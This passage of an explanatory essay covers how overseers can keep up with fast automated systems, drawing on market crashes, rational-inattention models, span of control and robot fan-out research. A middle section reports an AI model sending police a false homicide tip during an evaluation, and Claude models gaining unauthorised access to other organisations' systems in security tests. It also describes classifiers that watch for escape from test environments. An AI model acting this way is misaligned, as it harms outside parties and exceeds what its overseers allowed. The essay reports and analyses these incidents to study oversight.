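A mistake in the observation grows as fast as the overspending, though. If the dashboard is off by $10, a 30-minute prediction is off by $80 and a one-hour prediction by $640. A mistake about the growth rate is worse. Suppose the reviewer believes the overspending doubles every ten minutes when it really doubles every nine. Over half an hour, the reviewer expects it to grow eightfold, but it grows tenfold. Over two hours, the reviewer expects it to grow by a factor of about 4,100, but the true factor is about 10,300.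 A predictor also can't account for a new fault that starts during the delay.

In the 1960s, people operating remote arms with a time delay found that they could avoid having to predict the arm's motion by making a small movement, waiting to see the result, and then moving again. This was slow but reliable because the arm stayed where it was while they waited. The same strategy is not reliable when a fault keeps growing during the wait.

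### Markets that outran their supervisors

Financial markets provide the best-documented cases, since exchanges record every trade and regulators investigate the disasters. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, in what is called the Flash Crash. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. It describes how a large trader started a program at 2:32 pm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

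High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, then began passing contracts back and forth. Trading volume rose, so the program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers. In about 15 seconds, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, and the price dropped by 1.7%. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Economists still dispute how much the selling program contributed to the fall, but no exchange official could have diagnosed the problem and halted trading within those 15 seconds.

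Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had more time to respond but still failed to prevent heavy losses. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, a technician had not copied new software to one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, that server began running an obsolete function that kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market and traded 397 million shares. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

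According to the order, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. Once trading began, employees tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers then ran the obsolete function too, so the late correction made the losses grow faster. Delay wasn't the whole cause of the disaster, since more reviewers reading the same emails might have prevented it.

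Some events happen too fast for people to respond. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes, in which the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or more than ten per trading day. The pattern of events changed at durations below about one second. For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that the king is in check.

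Johnson and colleagues attributed the change to a transition from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) instead attributes such events mainly to a type of order that can sweep through the available prices on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. Under either explanation, people could not correct a spike while it lasted. The market kept operating through thousands of spikes, so a disturbance far too fast for people to correct can still do limited damage if something else ends it.

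### A false tip to the police

A slow event can also go uncorrected for a long time if nobody notices it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and that the police learned of it on 7 October. Anthropic dates the notification to 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). By the police's dates, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

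The model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. Monitoring should have covered this gap in the rules set in advance, but it was too slow.

The consequences were small. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam and that it had never reached investigators. In the model, g was close to zero, so an 81-day delay did little more damage than a one-day delay would have. But the spam filter was not part of Anthropic's oversight, and a detective who had received the tip might have spent days on it long before Anthropic knew it existed.

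This was not the company's only slow discovery. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only after finding a set of transcripts in August that an earlier search had missed. For both discoveries, the recorded evidence had existed for months. Most of the delay came before anyone had a decision to make, so faster decisions would have saved very little time.

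### Limits set in advance

An automatic limit removes the human delay because people have made the decision beforehand. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash is one example. US exchanges also have market-wide circuit breakers, which now halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except near the end of the day. At 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate automatic controls, including ones that tied its trading to limits on the firm's total exposure. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a cap on hourly spending or on the number of files it can delete before a person checks.

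The limit also stops legitimate activity, and a badly chosen one can cause the behaviour it is meant to prevent. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause at a 5% fall and closure for the day at 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days. Many observers concluded that traders had rushed to sell before the next halt, and regulators suspended the rule that week. Limits on separate parts of a system can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds while some of the shares inside them weren't trading.

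Limits also restrict only what they measure. A cap on the number of forms would not have stopped the false tip, because one form was enough. Anthropic responded with a much broader limit, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. That should prevent another false tip from an evaluation, but it also prevents Anthropic from testing how models behave on the live web.

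### Fast loops inside slow ones

In supervisory control, a computer makes quick corrections and a person adjusts its goals, so the two loops can run at different speeds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an AI classifier that watches for models trying to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the fast loop has already contained the attempt, the person can take an hour to decide whether the alarm was justified and whether the classifier needs changing.

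The human delay still matters, but people now have to keep up only with whatever gets past the inner loop. If automatic budget controls slowed overspending from doubling every ten minutes to doubling once a day, the reviewer would have almost 35 hours to respond instead of 14 minutes.

This arrangement takes engineering work, and every false alarm ends a legitimate task. It fails when the inner loop doesn't recognise the fault. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic tested new blocking tools on all the cases in its October report, including the false tip, and the tools stopped every one. The tools needed to pass this test, but passing is weak evidence that they would stop new cases, since developers can fit a tool to cases they already know.

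An inner loop can also cause the trouble. The selling program in the Flash Crash was an automatic controller that did what its owner had set it to do. It tracked trading volume, which usually indicates that the market can absorb more sales but did not during the crash. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control. They point out that systems of nested controllers can become dangerous even when every component behaves exactly as intended. Someone therefore has to test the loops together. Their analysis covers a simple control system and leaves out groups of interacting AI agents, where the danger may well be greater.

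### Actions that people can undo

If people can easily undo an action, a late correction may be good enough. A company could have its agents work on copies of files, or keep old versions of a database, so that people can reverse changes. It could also hold outgoing emails for 15 minutes so that a reviewer has time to respond before they are sent. The drawbacks are extra storage, the work of merging copies, and slower replies to customers.

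Reversal also depends on other people. Exchanges can't cancel trades freely, because each cancellation takes back a gain the other party thought was theirs. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels, but after Knight's accident they cancelled trades in only six stocks, and the firm bore most of its losses.

A mistake also gets harder to undo as other work builds on it. Restoring yesterday's database would remove a wrong price, but also today's genuine orders, and it wouldn't recall invoices already sent. Some effects can't be reversed. A company can retract a false tip, but it can't give investigators back the time they spent on it or make a stranger forget a leaked password.

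### Slowing the process itself

The last remedy is to reduce g. If halving the agents' speed also made a fault take twice as long to double, the reviewer of the 20 agents would have about 29 minutes instead of 14, but the company would lose half the agents' output. Slowing the agents works even for faults nobody has foreseen, which is its main advantage over a spending limit or a classifier.

Similarly, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capability so that risk prevention would have time to keep up. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Anthony Aguirre uses a related image of a slow chief executive.

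Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would include a speed limit. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors in a chain that people neither direct nor understand.

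The wait would matter most if development became very fast. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model with the help of the last one. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by a third. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would triple the cycle to 90 days. These figures assume that work stops during the wait. In practice, researchers could keep working with older models, so the effect would be smaller.

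*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the proposed rule's effect. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. He welcomes the proposal but wants a longer wait.

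Anthropic has begun with less. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks in total.

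Whether any of these waits is long enough depends on how quickly people find faults. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip, so a 60-day wait would have ended before anyone knew about it, while a 90-day wait would have left 18 days to respond. Evaluators who study a new model intensively should be faster, but only if the company uses the wait for testing. Companies might also avoid the rule by releasing a series of slightly improved models, none "significantly" more capable than the last.

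Waiting also delays the benefits of better models and gives an advantage to competitors who don't wait. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

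## What should an overseer with limited attention check?

Overseers should look where what they find is most likely to change an important decision. If faults are rare enough relative to the effort needed to find them, it can be rational not to look at all. Slowing the agents gives a reviewer more time for each action, but the reviewer in the running example can still read only 30 of 600 actions an hour and must choose which ones.

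Economists analyze such choices with rational inattention, a theory Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. According to *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026), the theory's central idea is that people divide limited attention among possible signals by weighing how informative each one is against how hard it is to acquire.

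### Paying for information

In the standard model, a decision-maker starts with a belief, for example that an action has a 2% chance of being faulty. Before deciding, they can choose any kind of observation, from a glance to a full investigation. Each unit of mutual information between the observation and the truth takes attention, which the model counts as a loss of κ, in the same units as the losses from mistakes. The formulas below measure information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

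Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay proved in 2015 that the best policy has a simple form, known as a logit rule. The probability of choosing action a when the true state is x is

P(a|x) = P(a)·e^(u(a,x)/κ) / Σ P(b)·e^(u(b,x)/κ),

where u(a,x) is the payoff, P(a) is how often the person chooses a overall, and the sum runs over all available actions b. In words, people start from habit and tilt towards whatever pays best in the case in front of them. When attention is cheap, the tilt is strong and they nearly always choose correctly. When it is expensive, they mostly do what they usually do. The habit isn't arbitrary, since P(a) must itself be the best overall frequency for the mix of cases the person faces.

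Suppose that the penalty is 10 for missing a fault, 1 for blocking a sound action and zero for a correct verdict. With κ = 2, a fault multiplies the odds that the reviewer blocks the action by e^(10/2), or about 148, while a sound action divides them by about 1.65. If 2% of actions are faulty, the best overall blocking rate is 4.4%. The reviewer then blocks 87% of the faulty actions and 2.7% of the sound ones. Across the 20 agents, the reviewer catches between ten and eleven of the 12 faults each hour, on average, and wrongly blocks 16 sound actions. The model includes a penalty for using attention but no limit on the total, so one person can look at all 600 actions.

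### When it pays to stop looking

A reviewer who never blocks anything has no reason to pay for information. To find out when this is the best policy, imagine that such a reviewer considers blocking a very small share of actions, chosen with the best information for the price. Putting the logit rule into the reviewer's average payoff, minus the cost of attention, shows that this helps only if

p·(e^(10/κ) − 1) > (1 − p)·(1 − e^(−1/κ)),

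where p is the fault rate. The left side is the gain from faulty actions and the right side is the loss from sound ones. Solving for p gives the threshold for looking:

p > (1 − e^(−1/κ)) / (e^(10/κ) − e^(−1/κ)).

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, derive a general version of this threshold for yes-or-no decisions. They also derive an upper one, above which the person says yes to everything without looking. With the costs in the example, the two thresholds are:

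| Attention price κ | Approve everything unread if the fault rate is below | Block everything unread if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.27% | 40% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 14% |

At a fault rate of 2%, a rational reviewer reads when κ is below about 4.1, as at κ = 2, and approves everything unread when it is higher, as at κ = 5. As κ, the penalty on attention, increases, both thresholds approach 1/11, or 9.1%, which is the break-even fault rate for someone who can't learn anything more. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives the general formula for that rate as the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from a false alarm and a miss.

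Approving everything unread is therefore not always negligent. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the fault rate, and a reviewer who has stopped reading cannot directly see it change. If an update to the agents raised the rate from 2% to 6%, the reviewer with κ = 5 should start reading, but would learn of the change only from the damage or from someone else who had checked.

### Why better AI may not reduce missed faults

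The proofs by Boyacı and colleagues imply that, as long as the reviewer reads at all, the share of approved actions that are faulty equals the lower threshold, whatever the original fault rate was. With κ = 2, about 0.27% of approved actions are faulty whether the agents get 2% or 10% of their actions wrong, because the reviewer checks worse agents more carefully.

Suppose a better model cuts the agents' fault rate from 2% to 0.27%. The reviewer then stops reading, and the number of faults that get through hardly changes, from roughly 1.5 an hour to 1.6. The company saves the reviewer's attention and avoids 16 wrongful blocks an hour, which may be worth a lot, but fewer faults will get through only if the model improves further.

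This is efficient if the reviewer bears both the effort of checking and the harm from missed faults. Usually, though, the reviewer supplies the effort while the company bears the harm. If the reviewer felt only a fifth of the harm from a missed fault, 2 instead of 10, the threshold at κ = 2 would rise from 0.27% to 19%.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. They call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". Even if a person and an AI system together would give the best results, a company may rationally delay adopting the AI, let it run alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

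Under a simple contract, the payment needed to make checking worthwhile for a reviewer rises as faults become rarer. Suppose that checking an action takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer, and the company can penalize a careless reviewer only by withholding the payment for an action that turns out to be faulty. A reviewer who approves without looking loses the payment only when there is a fault, so checking is worthwhile only if the payment is at least $1 divided by the fault rate. That is $50 per action at a 2% fault rate and $500 at 0.2%.

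A bonus for each fault caught would be cheaper. It would also have to be $50 or $500, but the company would pay it so rarely that it would average $1 per action. The company would need to penalize false alarms so that reviewers don't flag everything, and reviewers would have to tolerate long periods without a bonus. The strength of the paradox therefore depends on which outcomes a company can verify and reward.

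Bastani and Cachon also conclude that companies benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. This fits the threshold model. At κ = 5, a reviewer does not read the work if faults are spread evenly through it at a rate of 2%. If the same faults all fell within one recognizable fifth of the work, the rate there would be 10%, and reading that fifth would be worthwhile.

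### Help from a machine

Software can create such a division by examining part of the evidence first. In the main model of *Human and Machine*, the machine's check either rules out one of two possible states or makes that state more likely, and the person then decides how much more to learn.

Suppose that software correctly clears 480 of the 600 actions and passes the other 120, including all 12 faults, to the reviewer with κ = 5. Before the software was added, this reviewer did nothing. The reviewer now reads and catches about ten faults an hour, but also blocks 39 sound actions. The loss from mistakes falls from 120 to about 59 an hour, although the filter has added both work and false alarms.

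Boyacı and colleagues prove that machine input can have both of these side effects. The extra effort tends to appear when reviewers have little attention to spare, so a company that buys a filter to relieve its most overloaded reviewers might make them busier. The researchers also prove that machine input never lowers accuracy if the two kinds of mistake are equally serious. In the example, one kind is worse, and wrong verdicts rise from 12 to 41 an hour, though most are now the less serious kind.

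Machine advice can make decisions worse if there are more than two possibilities. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, give the example of a treatment that greatly helps severely ill patients, slightly helps low-risk ones and harms a third group. Without advice, a doctor orders tests before deciding. Advice can shift the doctor's belief far enough that the tests no longer seem worth doing, even though they would have been more useful than the advice. With four or more possibilities, advice can also draw attention away from the distinctions with the highest stakes.

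Chen and colleagues prove that, under a broad family of attention costs, AI advice can't lower the average quality of decisions when a reviewer only has to separate sound actions from faulty ones. But it can lower quality when the reviewer has to diagnose which of several faults has occurred. They also show that more accurate advice isn't always a remedy, because quality can fall before it rises as advice becomes more informative.

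Designers also have to choose whether to show reviewers a probability or a recommendation. Gans argues that an AI system should usually learn calibrated probabilities, with the costs of mistakes applied afterwards, because a system trained around one set of costs may discard information that people need when their priorities change. But if using a probability takes reviewers enough effort, it can be better to build the 10-to-1 cost ratio into the AI and have it flag any action with more than a 9.1% chance of being faulty.

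### When machines check people

Dong and colleagues note that few researchers have applied rational inattention to people working with AI. Some of the best field data come from sport, where the roles are reversed and machines check human decisions.

Since 2006, tennis players at many tournaments have been able to challenge officials' "in" or "out" calls, which a camera system called Hawk-Eye then settles in front of the crowd. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 matches without this review with 589 that had it. A mistaken "out" call is more awkward to reverse than a mistaken "in" call, because it has already stopped the rally and the umpire must decide whether to replay the point.

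Officials seem to have responded by calling more close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Taken alone, the second change could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes is statistically significant. That difference shrinks and loses significance when the sample is limited to tournaments that had matches both with and without review.

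It is less clear that officials paid more attention. An earlier version, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), reported that the overall mistake rate fell. It also fitted a rational inattention model and estimated that, under review, umpires cared twice as much about wrongly calling a ball out. The November 2026 revision drops that model from its main argument. Almog and colleagues now estimate a statistically insignificant 1.1-point fall in the error rate for balls within 100 mm of the line. Officials made more mistakes than before on serves within 20 mm of the line.

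Managers of reviewers have reason to watch for a similar shift in calls. A reviewer who wrongly blocks an agent may hear complaints within minutes, while a missed fault may not surface for months. If reviewers respond to this difference as the tennis officials did, they will drift towards approval even while checking as carefully as before.

Major League Baseball introduced a similar challenge system in 2026. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that overruled umpires adjusted their later calls near the same edge of the strike zone. The adjustment did not consistently last into the next game, so occasional corrections may not retrain a reviewer for long.

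Baseball players also oversee umpires' ball and strike calls with a limited number of challenges. Each team starts a game with two and loses one only if the challenge fails. Players made 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games and won 53.6% of them, but left many wrong calls unchallenged. Lee and colleagues found that players' choices depended more on what they could readily see than on the exact geometry of the strike zone. Leaving some wrong calls unchallenged may have been sensible, since a team might save a challenge for a more important pitch.

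### Which actions to read first

The threshold model treats every action alike. A reviewer with many kinds of work could instead rank actions by the loss that a minute of review prevents. This is the chance of a fault, times the chance that review catches it, times the loss it would cause, divided by the minutes the review takes. Suppose each review takes two minutes and catches any fault. Reviewing actions with a 2% fault rate and a loss of 10 per fault prevents an average loss of 0.1 per minute. Reviewing actions with a 0.5% fault rate and a loss of 100 per fault prevents 0.25 per minute, so the reviewer should check those first.

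Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers a more elaborate theory of how to spread review across AI-run work. Its capacity theorem treats each task as a noisy yes-or-no signal. If ε₀ is the error rate without review, ε₁ the error rate with it and B the share of tasks reviewed, the capacity in bits per task is

C = (1 − B)·[1 − H(ε₀)] + B·[1 − H(ε₁)],

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. For the 20 agents, an unreviewed action carries 0.86 bits and a perfectly reviewed one carries 1 bit, so 5% coverage gives 0.866 bits. Doubling the coverage would add just 0.007.

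The proof assumes that the reviewer picks tasks at random and that a record shows which ones they reviewed. Under those conditions the best policy is to use the whole review budget, so the theorem can't be used to choose which actions to check. The proof also relies on codes that spread a message over many tasks, and ordinary office work doesn't use such codes.

A second formula is easier to apply. If agents succeed at a share σ of tasks without help and the reviewer catches a share c of their errors, reaching a quality target q requires coverage of at least

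(q − σ) / ((1 − σ)·c).

In Azevedo's example, σ = 55%, c = 65% and the target is 80%, so the overseer must review 85% of the output. The agents in the running example succeed 98% of the time, so a perfect reviewer would have to check half of their actions to reach 99%. A reviewer who caught 39% of faults, like the participants in the silent-defect experiment, would reach only 98.8% even after checking every action.

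Azevedo's allocation rule assigns each kind of work to supervised agents in proportion to σ·√(σ(1 − σ)), where σ is the agents' success rate, up to a limit based on trust. The amount peaks where agents succeed about 75% of the time. Azevedo argues that supervision adds most at that level, because very weak agents produce too much work that needs redoing and reviews of very strong agents rarely find anything. Putting review where it improves quality most is sound, but the 75% figure depends on the cost function Azevedo assumes and doesn't account for some faults being far more harmful than others.

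The paper has a separate rule for ordering reviews, which ranks tasks by 1/(σ(1 − σ)). Azevedo says this concentrates on the most uncertain outcomes, but the score is lowest when agents succeed half the time, which is when the outcome is most uncertain. Ranking tasks by loss prevented per minute is simpler and avoids this problem.

*Minimal Oversight* is more persuasive about a measurement error that it calls masking. If agents get two-thirds of their work right and a reviewer corrects 70% of the errors, 90% of the finished work is right. A manager who judged the agents by the finished work would overestimate their success rate by 35% and might remove the review that accounts for the difference. Companies should therefore record how often agents are right before anyone corrects them.

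### Questions that compete for one person

Any ranking that scores each task separately can fail when agents are waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that each lack a piece of information. An agent can search old records for it, ask the human, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The human is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

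In one example, task A is urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of finding the answer. Task B is less urgent, and a search has only a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the human should answer A first. But if there is also a task C that only the human can resolve, the human should answer B first, because a search will probably answer A in the meantime and leave the human free for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so no score based on each task alone can give the right order in both cases.

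Wang and colleagues therefore calculate a price of shared attention for each pair of tasks, which is the extra cost of assigning one human to both tasks instead of one to each. When neither task can proceed without an answer, the price is the smaller of their delay costs per period multiplied by the average number of periods until the human is available. If a manager is available half the time and delays cost 4 and 1 per period, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2.

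The policy adds up these prices to choose what every agent should do next. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the best possible. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than with three standard rules for when to ask. The policy also had the lowest average cost in a trial where AI agents carried out procurement tasks.

It is sometimes better for agents to ask more questions. An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply, whereas searching for the answer would take time from that work. Letting agents withdraw a question if they find the answer can also lead them to ask more while reducing the total burden.

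These results assume that human answers are always correct and that someone knows the chance that each search will succeed. They also assume that the agents know what they don't know, which matters more for oversight. An agent that confidently deletes the wrong files doesn't ask a question, so even with a good system for handling questions, the reviewer still has to look for faults that no agent has reported.

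### Do people allocate attention this way?

The main objection to rational inattention is that people may not choose what to check nearly as well as it assumes. The evidence is mixed. Dong and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Vasconcelos and others that over-reliance on AI is partly strategic, with people weighing the effort of checking against the ease of accepting. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which tennis players used their challenges nearly optimally.

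The silent-defect experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. Most participants who missed a defect seem not to have thought of the right test, even when it was quick. In the theory, a rationally inattentive reviewer always knows which observations are available. A checklist might help such participants more than extra time would.

The model's penalty for attention is also questionable. It is proportional to the information in the verdict, which falls as faults become rarer. The penalty for a perfect verdict is κ × 0.098 at a fault rate of 2% but only κ × 0.014 at 0.2%, although a real reviewer has to read for two minutes in either case. If a perfect review has a fixed penalty F and most actions are sound, looking is worthwhile only when the fault rate p satisfies 10p > F. With F = 0.3, the threshold is 3%, and getting better at gathering small pieces of information would not lower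 it. The penalty may also change during the day, for example if a reviewer gets tired.

Companies rarely measure κ, but they could estimate it with the logit rule. With the losses in the example, the odds of blocking a faulty action should be e^(11/κ) times the odds of blocking a sound one. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and its users turned down about 3% of ordinary requests. If those requests were harmless and the two groups are comparable, κ is about 6.8. A reviewer with that κ would approve everything unread whenever fewer than 3.9% of actions were faulty.

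We can't tell from that estimate whether attention took the testers a lot of effort or they had little at stake. They had no code of their own to lose. If they felt only a tenth of the assumed losses, the same behavior would imply a κ of about 0.68. An employer could separate the two explanations by varying the reward for catching planted faults and measuring how much detection improves.

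## How many AI agents can one person supervise?

One person can usually keep track of about three to six semi-independent machines, judging by experiments with simulated robots and by the habits of programmers who use AI coding agents. The number rises if each machine can safely run alone for longer. Besides choosing which actions to read, a supervisor has to remember what each agent is doing and how its work affects the others.

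### Counting relationships

Management writers first asked this question about human subordinates. They use the term "span of control" for the number of people one supervisor manages directly. Graicunas argued in *Relationship in Organization* (1933, reprinted 1937) that supervisors underestimate their load because they count only the people who report to them.

Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. He has a direct relationship with each, and he also has to consider what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick. Meeting them together adds two more relationships, since each man behaves differently in front of the other. That makes six. For n subordinates, there are n direct relationships, n(n − 1) cross relationships and n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships, which add up to

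n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

Four subordinates give 44 relationships, five give 100 and six give 222. Adding the fifth person increases the team's working capacity by 25% but the number of relationships by 127%. The reviewer's 20 agents give about 10.5 million relationships.

The formula counts every possible group, whether or not it ever meets. Graicunas also gave a lower count, which includes each pair and group once and comes to 41 for five subordinates and 78 for six. He recommended a maximum of five subordinates, and preferably four, but the formula doesn't prove this limit. He assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers for four subordinates.

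He made an exception for subordinates whose work doesn't overlap. In the First World War, a general commanding a British infantry division had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. If the 20 agents work on unrelated tasks, the reviewer has only 20 direct relationships to follow. If they form five separate teams of four, the formula gives 44 relationships per team, or 220 in total.

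Keeping agents' work separate therefore matters more than the exact number of agents. Long, Shi and colleagues (*ParallelPilot*, 2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organization who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most put considerable effort into dividing the work so that the agents wouldn't make conflicting changes.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers count minutes instead of relationships. Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can run, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a way to measure how much attention a robot demands. The usual formula is

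fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the expected time an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is the expected time the operator then needs to bring it back to peak performance. If a robot can run alone for 15 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the operator can serve three others in the meantime, so the fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, is four.

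This is an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to serve the others. One robot that needs frequent attention can make a team unmanageable. Similarly, if an AI agent that needs an answer every minute shares a supervisor with agents that each take five minutes to review, that agent will spend much of its time waiting.

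The "plus one" is the robot the operator is attending to. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood count only robots that are making progress. A robot can make progress while it has the operator's attention, as a car does while its driver steers, but a coding agent that has finished its turn does nothing until the user replies. For such agents, the formula gives the number a person can supervise, and the average number working is one lower.

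### Experiments with robot operators

Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested how performance changes with the number of robots a person directs. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze in eight-minute sessions. They sent the robots to collect objects, located a city on a map before each pickup, and had to get every robot out of the maze before the session ended. Their score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots left inside.

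The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, though they fetched more from deep in the maze. The larger teams also lost more robots. The best team size was between four and six. As teams grew, operators spent about as long on each interaction but got worse at choosing which robot to help, even though the screen showed a warning beside any robot that needed input.

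The fan-out formula gave the right range only when Crandall and Cummings used measurements from the six- and eight-robot sessions. With fewer robots, operators had time to spare and kept redirecting robots that could have continued alone, which made neglect time look short. A company that times its staff while each person supervises two agents could likewise underestimate how many agents each person can handle.

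The number of robots one person can supervise also depends heavily on what the robots can do. Olsen and Wood held races in which eight people each had 18 simulated robots available to search a maze. On average, participants kept 1.46 robots working when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 when they could bounce off obstacles, and 5.11 when they could plan a route around them. With fewer obstacles, participants kept 9.09 of the route-planning robots working.

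Speed had the opposite effect. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, so participants couldn't keep even one robot busy all the time. Faster robots reached the next obstacle sooner, so they needed new instructions sooner. An AI agent that became faster without becoming more reliable would likewise reach its next question or mistake sooner.

### Waiting and losing track

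The basic formula assumes that the operator always notices at once when a robot needs help and is free to give it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time robots spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them with piloting experience, each supervise four simulated military drones. A drone waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't realised it needed help. They counted a wait as the second kind only if the operator wasn't doing anything else, so these operators had time to act but didn't know they should.

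Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity in the busier sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop occurred with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Another version flagged upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak, but it suggests that a dashboard designed to help operators can distract them.

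The revised formula may overcorrect. When Crandall and Cummings applied it to their maze experiment, its predictions were consistent but too low, possibly because the operator works with one robot while another queues, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time.

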